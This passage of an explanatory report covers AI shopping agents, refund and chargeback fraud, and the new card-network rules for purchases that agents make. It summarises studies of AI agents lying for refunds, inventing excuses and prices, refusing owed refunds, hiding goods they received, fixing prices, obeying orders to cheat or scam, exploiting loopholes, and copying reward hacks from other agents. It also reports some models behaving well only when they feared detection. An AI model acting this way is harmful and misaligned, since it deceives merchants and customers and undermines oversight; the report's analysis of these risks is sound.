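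Careless agents are therefore most likely to spread where refunds are nearly full or checks still take a lot of effort. For instance, an agent buying shoes may have to interrupt its user to ask for a foot measurement, and people may prefer an agent that doesn't.

Cheaper checks do not remove the incentive to lie. A careful agent with 50-cent checks that also made false claims on 5% of its correct orders would earn $10.58 if merchants flagged 5% of those claims, more than any of the original three agents. Competition would favour making false claims if the people choosing agents measured only the money. A developer that forbade lying would give up $1.56, or about 15%, and whether it could afford to would depend on what its rivals were allowed to do.

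## What AI agents have done when cheating or refusing refunds paid

The dishonest agent in that comparison lied whenever it expected to profit. Real agents are less consistent, and at least one test has given them the chance to lie for a refund as a buyer might. In *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, asked six personal assistants to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day deadline for claims had passed. The agents could read the live web and write emails, but Vals AI intercepted every message and simulated the replies.

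Some of the agents lied. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 told five organisations about an illness in the user's family and falsely claimed that it explained the late request. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the user could not complete her bank's identity checks, such as being abroad. Three agents threatened to go to court. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of the user's member of parliament. A person spending five minutes on each message would have worked almost 16 hours to recover £350.

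The test supports the earlier models' assumptions that software makes persistence almost effortless and that an agent may lie for its user when the user has asked only for the money. But the agents lied about why the claim was late or why the user could not prove her identity. None had to decide whether to report a parcel missing after it had arrived. *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that the goal was impossible, so honest effort could not succeed. An agent with an honest way to save money might behave better. The test is also too small, with one refund and six agents, to show how often agents lie.

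Most other evidence is indirect, because it comes from agents that followed orders to cheat, ran a business or wrote code.

### Orders to cheat

Zhang and colleagues found that people who have decided to lie already use AI to forge evidence for refund claims. Other users would never tell an agent to lie, but they might tell it to get back as much money as it can. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on how people delegate dishonesty. In the first, 597 participants each saw ten die rolls in private and earned 1 to 6 cents per roll, depending on the number reported. Reporting honestly would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

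Some participants reported their own rolls, while others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

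A second experiment with 801 people, about half of whom chose to delegate, produced similar rates. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to state the lie explicitly. In the earlier model of false claims, the dial would lower the user's moral discomfort.

A shopping app with a "maximum savings" setting would resemble the dial, since users could profit from false claims without asking for them. But 85% of users would not necessarily choose that setting. In the study, nobody could check the die rolls, overreporting them hurt no customer or shop, and participants had only cents at stake. Someone who turned the dial for an extra 25 cents might still object to an app falsely telling a small shop that a parcel never came.

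In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter asked for at least some cheating, and they did not ask AI agents for it significantly more often than human agents. The agents differed much more in whether they obeyed. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

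Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task in which participants' earnings were taxed and the tax went to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money.

The researchers also added warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced cheating less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked better at the end of the user's message than in the background instructions that a developer writes. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, usually refused to cheat on the die task after any of the warnings, but the newer models were harder to dissuade. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models more strongly to please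 users.

An agent's provider may therefore need to forbid particular lies, such as a false report of non-delivery, and attach the ban to every request, because a user who wants a false refund has no reason to add it. The provider would also have to anticipate each lie, and there are many possible false complaints about a single purchase.

In another of the experiments, participants chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports, and they preferred dishonest ones. They were also more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This supports the earlier argument that users who compare agents by earnings would not reject those that lie. However, 74% of participants in the later studies said they would rather do the task themselves next time. Reporting ten die rolls takes little effort, so people may be keener to delegate a refund claim that takes 45 minutes.

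These models are now several generations old. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether ten newer ones would follow a more harmful order, to run an advance-fee scam in which a buyer pays for the delivery of a "free" item. The researchers used ordinary instructions and did not try to bypass the models' safety training. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), but the buyer was also an AI model, so the figure does not show how many people would pay.

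A model willing to take a stranger's money for nothing would probably also send a shop a false complaint if its user asked. Not all models are this obedient, since two of the ten were much less willing to play the seller. The researchers gave the models that role, so the experiment does not show whether a model would think of the scam by itself.

### Refunds from the seller's side

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a business in which an AI model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a year to make as much money as it can. Nobody tells the model to cheat. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. Customers email to ask for refunds on faulty items, and the model decides whether to pay.

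In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computation because there was no clear penalty. Matching GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds would have cost it only about $108 more per run, roughly 1% of the $11,182 it averaged when it ran the business alone, so refunds probably had little influence on which model won.

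Opus 5 handled refunds as a seller without scruples would if nobody enforced the rules. It ignored complaints that deserved a refund, but it didn't falsely promise refunds, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 went further and lied to customers about refunds. The business magazine Inc. describes how it offered a customer $3.50 and then reconsidered.

Later models did not become consistently more or less honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three models released after Opus 5 with earlier ones. The balances below are averages for models running the business alone, but some of the conduct described comes from the Arena.

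| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Paid almost no refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Refused most refunds and lied to suppliers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid $655 in refunds over six Arena runs |
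| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused refunds and lied to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Lied about refunds |

The table shows no simple link between earning money and behaving badly. The most profitable model never lied, but the second most profitable did. GPT-5.5, which is not in the table, refunded every customer in the Arena and still made more money than Opus 4.7. The order in the middle of the table is uncertain because Andon Labs gives margins of more than $1,000 either way for its leaderboard balances.

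Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no lying about refunds or other deception by Claude Opus 4.8, although the model still joined price-fixing schemes. It also made much less money than Opus 4.7, but this is weak evidence that honesty reduces profit, because most of its problems had nothing to do with honesty. It often left its machine nearly empty, set prices too high, and sent fraudulent wholesalers about 30 times as much money as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on a supplier's "membership".

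A developer who kept whichever model earned more would still have chosen Opus 4.7, getting its refusal to pay refunds along with its better stock management. Selection for profit can therefore spread dishonesty even when dishonesty adds little to the profit. The same could happen with a shopping agent that finds good prices and also files false claims.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and was the only model to start price-fixing in five Arena runs, yet it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In 12 runs of other business simulations, it formed price cartels in nine, compared with four for Opus 4.8.

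But Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Insurance fraud was the closest act in these tests to a false refund claim, so this is some evidence that a model can lie in negotiations and still refuse to invent a loss. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect the behaviour than on how much harm it does. If so, the model might not refuse to make a false claim that a shop is unlikely to check. For the late train claim, its successor, Fable 5.1, gave a false excuse that a company would find hard to disprove.

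The models also acted as buyers, ordering stock from wholesalers. When negotiating with a new supplier, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and claimed that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one available or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so this was not a memory error. Inventing a price to get a discount resembles inventing a product fault to get a refund, because the other side cannot easily check either claim.

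GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide them. A shopper's agent that behaved this way could keep a second parcel, or both a refund and a chargeback, without making a false claim, so a merchant that checked only for false claims would miss it.

These results don't show how the same models would act for an individual shopper, because the simulation scores them only on money, while a personal assistant might also consider its user's reputation or the risk of losing an account. They do suggest that merchants with AI customer service could cause some disputes themselves. A buyer whose valid request is ignored may go to the bank, and if the shop then treats the chargeback as friendly fraud, it will wrongly count a dispute caused by its own agent as abuse by the buyer.

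### What the models knew about the simulation

Refusing a simulated customer's refund hurts nobody, and some models seem to recognise this. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip one payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway", so it might have paid if the customer had been real. This is a serious objection to using Vending-Bench to predict how agents would treat real shops and customers.

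Knowing it is in a simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered what punishments the designers might have programmed, and once turned down a price agreement because it was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks fear of consequences explains the model's good conduct better than ethics does. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had cited integrity when it refused to collude. A model that behaves well because it expects to be punished in a test may behave worse with a shop that approves every claim under $20.

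The objection also cannot explain why the models differed so much. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 competed in the same simulation, and only one of them paid a meaningful amount in refunds. The models may have differed on whether the customers were real, but their training must also matter, if only by affecting how they treat customers they believe are fake.

Five days before Andon Labs published its Opus 5 results, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. TechFeed attributes the contrast partly to different test environments, since Anthropic used its standard audits and Andon Labs used a competition for money. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs answered the objection that the test was only a simulation by arguing that nobody has established whether models can tell a test from a real business as reliably as people tell a video game from real life.

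A shopping agent would face the same uncertainty in ordinary use. It might deal with a shop only through a web form and a chatbot, neither of which proves that a real person will bear the loss. An agent that is honest only when it believes someone real is affected could therefore mistake a real shop for a test and make false claims. Researchers could examine this by having agents handle small real purchases from a merchant that agreed to take part, then comparing their claims with those in a simulated shop.

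### Claims that stay within the wording of the rules

An agent can also exploit a protection without lying. Suppose a shop promises refunds for shoes that are "faulty or unworn and in their box". This could mean that faulty shoes always qualify, or that every pair must come back in its box. A customer who has thrown away the box will prefer the first reading, and the shop may prefer the second.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models rules with this structure in a tax problem and a card game. They told each model to pay as little tax or score as many points as possible. Each problem also appeared with the two payoffs swapped, so in the card game a model that always read the rule the same way would score 50 out of 100, and one that always picked the profitable reading would score 100.

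The stronger models tended to score above 50, which means they changed their reading to suit their interests. Of the three commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but even Claude scored far below 100. The tax results are harder to interpret because many models predicted that the government would prefer them to pay less.

In a simpler experiment, Choi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B keep as many objects as it could while complying with a user who asked for "some" of them. The model handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials. When asked what the user wanted, it always answered correctly that the user meant more than one, so it had not misunderstood the request.

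The models that exploited the loophole handed over one object whether they had ten or 10,000, and whether the objects were paper clips or sports cars. Choi and colleagues had expected models to be more generous when objects were cheap or plentiful, as people might be. If shopping agents were as indifferent to value, they would look for a favourable reading of the rules on a $4 book as readily as on a $400 television. Price protection stayed affordable only while most people didn't bother to claim on such small purchases.

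The experiments don't show that agents would do this unprompted, because the researchers gave each model a goal that conflicted with the user's request. Several models trained to reason at length never exploited the word "some". The models also answered each problem once and never learned how the other side reacted, whereas a shop could object or close the account. The commercial models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may be better at finding such loopholes or more reluctant to use them.

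Agents that work for shops may also help customers get around the rules. In an example from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a customer wanted a refund for resistance bands, but the shop's system had twice rejected the return. The customer asked the shop's agent, GPT-5.5, to reclassify the bands as defective. The agent said it could not do this and that no refund had gone through. It then advised the customer to request a manual review and supplied a sentence saying the bands had lost their elasticity in normal use.

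The study classed the reply as deceptive because the agent suggested, without evidence, that a refund should follow once someone corrected the order's status. The advice about wording could matter more to the shop. It helped an honest customer describe the problem if the bands had failed, but otherwise it helped write a false claim against the shop the agent worked for. One conversation cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that a shop should not let the same agent both advise customers on their claims and decide whether to believe them.

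### How cheating spreads between agents

Selection takes many rounds, but agents that can see each other's work may learn to cheat much faster, without any retraining. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task's grading to pass without doing the task properly.

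The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code that merely produced the answer needed to pass that test, and required the agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents that worked alone broke the rule 7% of the time.

Other agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Some agents also cheated without seeing an example. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such message.

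Agents copied some cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but the next agents to see those cheats copied the approach in 59 cases (34%). Adding a line about an audit that had reversed an acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

A shop's decision to pay a false refund claim would work much like the "accepted" label. If a provider's agents shared a history of claims, one false report of a missing parcel could encourage many others, and a shop that pays small claims without checking them would keep adding successes to that history. Recovering the money later might only partly undo the effect. Even a refused claim would show other agents what to try, so the provider might do better to remove false claims from the history, although Vaid did not test removal.

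Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed an earlier cheat without a label, compared with 82% when a label showed that the system had accepted it. This suggests that a provider should tell its refund agents which claims are forbidden before any such claim succeeds. If it waited for merchants to complain, agents would see the successful claims for weeks.

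Vaid also tracked cheating in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. On the first problem, the share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents limited the overall share to 12% after three rounds.

The effect of seeing an accepted cheat did not always last. Agents who had seen one cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. A provider could therefore limit this effect by starting each purchase in a new conversation, as long as the agents did not share a record of earlier claims.

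Cheating was the only way to pass the faulty test in these programming tasks, and an accepted cheat gave other agents working code to copy. Refunds are different because a shopping agent with a genuine complaint can usually succeed by telling the truth, and one without a complaint can finish its task without cheating. No shop or customer lost money in the experiments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would begin.

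The effect also varied by model. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, but from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Yet it refused customers' refunds and invented prices in Vending-Bench. Vaid cites a separate study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A shop or bank would therefore have to test an agent on refunds to learn whether it would file false claims, because a clean record in programming is weak evidence of how it deals with merchants.

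## How guarantees and dispute rules are being rewritten for purchases by AI agents

AI shopping agents give customers a new complaint, that "my agent bought the wrong thing". Luke Gebb, head of innovation at American Express, gave Digital Commerce 360 (2026) the example of a customer who asks for green shoes and gets a non-refundable red pair. The agent may have made a mistake, or the customer may have forgotten saying that any colour would do, or may have asked for red and then changed their mind. In each case the shop received an order for red shoes and delivered them. It can't tell the cases apart because it never saw what the customer told the agent.

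If the shop accepts returns, the customer can send the shoes back without giving a reason. The complaint matters more for purchases the customer can't return, such as travel. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family giving an agent $5,000 to arrange a holiday. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that leaves out checked bags. The family authorised every payment and each company supplied what the agent ordered, but the trip isn't the one the family asked for.

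A traveller whose plans had changed could tell the same story. Suppose a non-refundable fare costs $280 and a flexible one $400. Someone with a one-in-four chance of having to cancel could buy the cheaper ticket and blame the agent if they can't go. If such claims succeed 80% of the time, the excuse is worth an average of $56 per trip, before subtracting the effort, the discomfort of lying and the risk to the account.

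### No reason code for an agent's mistake

Disputes over agents' purchases use the same reason codes as other disputes, according to Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments*. The main codes cover purchases that the cardholder didn't authorise, charges that continued after a cancellation, and goods that were faulty or differed from their description. If an agent buys red shoes that the cardholder didn't want, the dispute fits none of these codes. Nobody stole the card, and the shoes match the shop's listing.

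A customer with a genuine complaint about an agent must therefore drop it or file it under a code for something else, such as an unauthorised purchase. Filing it under the wrong code can turn it into a false claim against a shop, which would then appear in fraud statistics.

Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants, argues that setting up an agent does not mean approving everything it buys. For each disputed order, the merchant would need to show that the user delegated the task, which cart they approved and which agent placed the order. Visa also makes no separate allowance for agents' orders in its monitoring ratio, so a shop that accepts them and gets more disputes as a result could face higher fees.

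### Who pays under US law

Cardholders are liable when a relative borrows their credit card and overspends, and the same rule may apply to AI agents. An agent that buys red shoes when the customer asked for green looks much like that relative, because the customer did ask it to buy shoes.

Debit card protection has a similar exception. Under Regulation E, a payment generally isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means to do so. The rule refers to a "person", so it may not cover software. State of AI, an unsigned online briefing, notes that no court had decided the question by April 2026. If the exception applies, customers will pay for their agents' mistakes.

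In *New Reg E Liability*, an article from the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, Lande (2026) warns of the opposite problem, that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E. Banks would have reason to worry if customers could get a refund just by blaming the software, since a bank can't tell any better than a shop what the customer asked for. A customer who approved the exact cart would have a much weaker case than one who gave an agent general instructions.

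As of April, the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California and New York had issued no guidance on purchases that an agent made but its user did not intend, according to State of AI. In June, Congressman Bill Foster expressed concern about whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent, in remarks that the Bank Policy Institute published as *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, has written a white paper on how Regulation E applies to agents. The hosts of *RegFi Episode 92*, a podcast from the law firm Orrick, discussed the paper with a focus on gaps in authorisation and liability.

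PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's opinion, given at a panel in November, that AI providers should bear the loss when their software goes beyond its instructions. Wagman wrote in the same month that no rule decides whether the user, the AI provider, the merchant, the platform or the payment company should pay. Mike Lozanoff, who runs JPMorgan Chase's services for merchants, said in an interview reposted by the consultancy TSG that "the rules here are not fully formed yet."

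### American Express's promise to cover agents' mistakes

American Express has gone furthest towards filling this gap. On 14 April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, under which it would refund customers for some agents' mistakes even if the merchant had done nothing wrong. Gebb said the customer with the red shoes would not have to pay for them.

The protection doesn't appear to be in force yet. In its announcement, American Express promised it only "in the future" and was still developing the system for registering agents. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November, is the first product to use American Express's tools for agents. On 4 December, Apetrei (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that purchases through the wallet keep the card's usual benefits and protections, but didn't mention any cover for the agent's own errors.

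The short terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set five conditions:

- The customer uses a US credit card that American Express issued.
- The developer has registered the agent and connected it to American Express's system.
- The agent has sent American Express the customer's purchase intent, and the customer has authenticated it.
- The purchase differs from that intent.
- The customer has first started a return with the merchant, if a return is possible.

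For a qualifying claim, American Express would refund the whole purchase and other reasonable costs that the mistake caused. The short terms don't cap the refund or the number of claims, but the company says it will publish full terms later and can change them at any time. It may reject claims that are fraudulent or based on a subjective wish, such as a request for the "best" hotel or a "really nice" one.

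### How the conditions limit false claims

The recorded intent makes it harder for a customer to invent an instruction afterwards. If they authenticated a request for red shoes, they can't later get a refund by saying they asked for green. Excluding subjective requests removes claims that nobody could check. The return requirement usually stops a customer from keeping both the shoes and the money, while someone who got the wrong pair loses little by sending it back.

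These conditions work less well for services. A traveller with a non-refundable fare has nothing to return, so if their plans change, they could look for any difference between the booking and the recorded request. Suppose they asked for an aisle seat and got a window seat. They might have been happy to fly anyway, but the error is real and the short terms refer to the full transaction amount. American Express could refuse such claims as too minor or refund only the difference in value, but its short terms don't explicitly provide for either.

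Customers could also lose valid claims because of how the agent records their request. The agent sends the customer's intent to American Express, so a developer that wanted fewer recorded errors could have it write "comfortable shoes" when the customer said "green shoes, size 8". The customer has to authenticate the record, but many people will probably approve it without reading closely. The terms also don't make clear whether the request or the cart counts as the intent if a customer asks for green shoes but approves a cart containing red ones on the agent's own approval screen.

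### Who would still have a reason to avoid mistakes

American Express proposes to pay for agents' mistakes itself, and its short terms don't require developers to repay it. Users would have less reason to prefer a careful agent, because a refund would cover their whole loss, leaving them only the trouble of trying a return and making a claim.

American Express's cover doesn't extend to every bad purchase. If a user asks for green shoes in a certain size and the agent buys a pair that falls apart in a month, the company would not treat the purchase as an agent error, because the agent followed its instructions. The user would therefore still benefit from an agent that read the reviews.

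American Express also has a financial reason to keep out agents that make too many errors. Suppose it earns 2% on each purchase, and an agent places 10,000 orders of $60. The company earns $12,000. If 1% of the orders are wrong and none can be returned, refunds cost it $6,000. If 3% are wrong, refunds cost $18,000, more than the company earned. American Express reserves the right to suspend or limit purchases by agents, so developers might try to avoid errors to keep their access, even though they don't pay for the refunds. The strength of this incentive depends on the error rate American Express tolerates, which the short terms don't specify.

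For *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, Kubinec (2026) asked the company what its promise would cost. Gebb answered that agents will improve and that confident customers will use their cards more. He also joked that there had probably been as many press releases about agents' purchases as actual purchases. With so few purchases, a promise without a stated cap costs little. Price protection also cost little until apps began claiming it automatically, and the cost of this promise could rise in the same way if shopping agents compare every order with their instructions and report each difference.

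The company is also trying to catch errors before it has to refund them. In October 2026 it presented a framework for checking each agent purchase against the customer's preferences and limits before payment, according to *Achats par IA* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek. This would help both the customer and the shop, because refusing an order for the wrong shoes costs much less than refunding it.

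### How a purchase mandate works

American Express's recorded intent is one version of a purchase mandate, a signed record of what a person authorised an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent are others. Suppose a customer asks for green running shoes in size 8, for no more than $90, delivered by Friday. The details differ between systems, but the order would go roughly like this:

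1. **The request.** The agent turns the customer's words into a list of limits, and the customer signs it, for example with a fingerprint check on a phone. The signature is a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the list afterwards.
2. **The cart.** The agent finds a pair for $84, and the shop replies with the item, size, total price and delivery date.
3. **The approval.** A customer who is present checks the cart and approves it, which creates a second record. If the customer is absent, the shop can compare the cart with the original limits and ask for confirmation if something looks wrong.
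4. **The payment.** The card network supplies a token, a substitute card number, so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.
5. **The dispute.** If the customer complains, the bank can compare the request with the cart.

Google's protocol records what a user asked for and what they approved, Wagman explains. Mastercard announced its own system on 5 March 2026 for establishing whether the customer authorised a purchase, whether the agent followed instructions, and whether anyone can prove it, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, Mastercard developed the system with Google and aligned it with Google's protocol, so shops may not need a separate system for each.

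Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals mainly with what happens before checkout. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can distinguish it from an unknown bot. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't by itself show that the customer wanted what the agent bought.

ChatGPT Wallet currently works only with the customer present. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), customers review the items, total and card for every purchase and then pass a security check, and their approval creates a record of what they authorised. These checks should prevent many mistakes, but they also make the customer responsible for noticing them.

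OpenAI expects users to delegate more later, within limits on spending, category or time period, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Wagman thinks approval of every purchase will not last, because an agent that needs it only speeds up checkout. Customers may be less eager to delegate payments. In a survey cited by PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

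### Budgets that last longer than one order

A signature on a single order can't show whether the customer has already spent their budget. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If the first three orders come to $240, a fourth for $75 exceeds the limit, even though the card details are valid and the shop did nothing wrong. A shop that received only the fourth order wouldn't know that it exceeded the limit.

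EMVCo, a standards body owned by six card networks including Visa, Mastercard and American Express, has proposed a shared record that payment companies could consult and update. EMVCo intends the record to work alongside signed records such as Mastercard's and to cover budgets, recurring orders and events after the sale. EMVCo published a draft on 1 September 2026 and took comments until the end of the month. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that the draft creates no new requirements for merchants yet.

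If a shop learns from a customer's shared limits that they will pay up to $90 for shoes, it has less reason to offer the shoes at $84. Wagman argues that merchants and banks should be able to verify the relevant limits without seeing the rest of the customer's private instructions. For example, a shop could learn only that its price is acceptable.

### What a signed record can and cannot prove

A mandate helps most when the complaint is about permission or a specific instruction. It helps much less with events after the payment.

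| Customer's complaint | Does a mandate settle it? |
|---|---|
| "I never ordered any shoes" | Mostly, if the approval required the customer's face or fingerprint |
| "I asked for green and got red" | Yes, if the signed request included the colour |
| "I asked for comfortable shoes" | No, because comfort is a matter of opinion |
| "The agent ignored a better offer" | No, unless someone also has a record of the other offers |
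| "The shoes never arrived" | No, the shop still needs evidence of delivery |
| "The shoes arrived torn" | No, someone has to examine them |

Vague instructions are likely to be common, because people hire help partly to avoid specifying everything. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* uses the example of a "quiet hotel room under $250". A bank can check the price but has no obvious way to decide whether a room beside a busy street is quiet enough. The customer could ask for a room that doesn't face the street, but would have to anticipate the problem.

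Wagman wants mandates to include priorities, acceptable trade-offs and instructions to stop and ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That instruction is useful because anyone can check whether the agent obeyed it, and it covers the purchases where mistakes are hardest to undo. But following even a detailed mandate doesn't prove that the agent acted in the customer's interest. If a shop paid the agent's provider to favour its shoes, every item in the cart could still match the signed request.

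As with Visa's use of past orders, some dishonest customers will probably switch to complaints about delivery or condition, which mandates can't settle.

### What merchants can use now

Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, has required a "final human review" of purchases by agents since July 2025, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* (2025). This makes it harder for a customer to argue that the agent acted alone. On 25 November 2026, Shopify began giving merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks on agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). This evidence is too new to have much of a record in disputes.

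American Express plans to let merchants send it the contents of the cart, which would show whether the merchant supplied what the agent ordered. Sharing the cart is optional, but it will make it easier for a merchant to show that the agent chose the disputed item. Otherwise, the merchant may have to rely on its own order records.

PayPal has kept its existing rules. To qualify for its Seller Protection, a merchant needs an eligible payment, proof that it sent or delivered the goods to the address on the transaction, and a timely reply to PayPal's questions. These rules don't depend on what the customer told the agent, so someone whose agent bought the wrong shoes would probably get no help from PayPal unless the merchant agreed to a return.

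PayPal also warns that even a small error rate in automated claims of non-delivery would matter at scale. If agents placed a million orders and wrongly reported 0.5% of them missing, merchants would face 5,000 false claims. Some could be mistakes, such as an agent misreading a courier's tracking page, so merchants couldn't tell from the total how many users or agents were lying. PayPal recommends tracked shipping and signatures on delivery, which work against both mistaken and dishonest claims.

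Merchants' fraud filters built to stop bots may also reject legitimate agents, turning good customers away (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). To prevent this, OpenAI has asked shops to recognise signed requests from agents and is working with several fraud-detection companies.

### Banks have started to block agents

Some banks are restricting agents before the law on refunds is clear. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that try to shop with a card number the customer gave them, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The payments company Stripe completes agents' purchases with a one-time virtual card, but merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs more to accept.

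In late November, American Express told customers that agents that sign in with a customer's username and password might no longer be able to connect, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). Banks have both security and financial reasons for such limits. Speakers at a conference covered by American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* explained that the party logging in might be the customer's own agent, and that the bank has to decide whether to trust it.

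The measures so far are at very different stages:

| Measure | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shopify's human review of agents' purchases | In force since July 2025 |
| JPMorgan's block on agents using card numbers | In force |
| ChatGPT Wallet's approval of each purchase | In force |
| Shopify's extra evidence for chargebacks | Available since 25 November |
| American Express's limits on agents signing in as customers | Announced to customers |
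| American Express's cover for agents' mistakes | Promised, with full terms to follow |
| EMVCo's shared record of budgets and instructions | Draft |
| EMVCo's possible system for identifying agents | Under consideration |

### Where the rules could tighten next

The following changes are forecasts. They follow from the incentives of banks and merchants, and from how they reacted to earlier abuse.

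**Compulsory registration** seems the most likely. American Express already requires it for the protection it has promised, and EMVCo may consider ways to identify agents and mark their transactions. Registration would also help banks link claims made by the same agent and spot unusual patterns. Small developers and people who run their own agents would lose most, because they may not be able to afford the checks or persuade a card network to admit them. Large AI companies would face less competition, which might raise users' fees.

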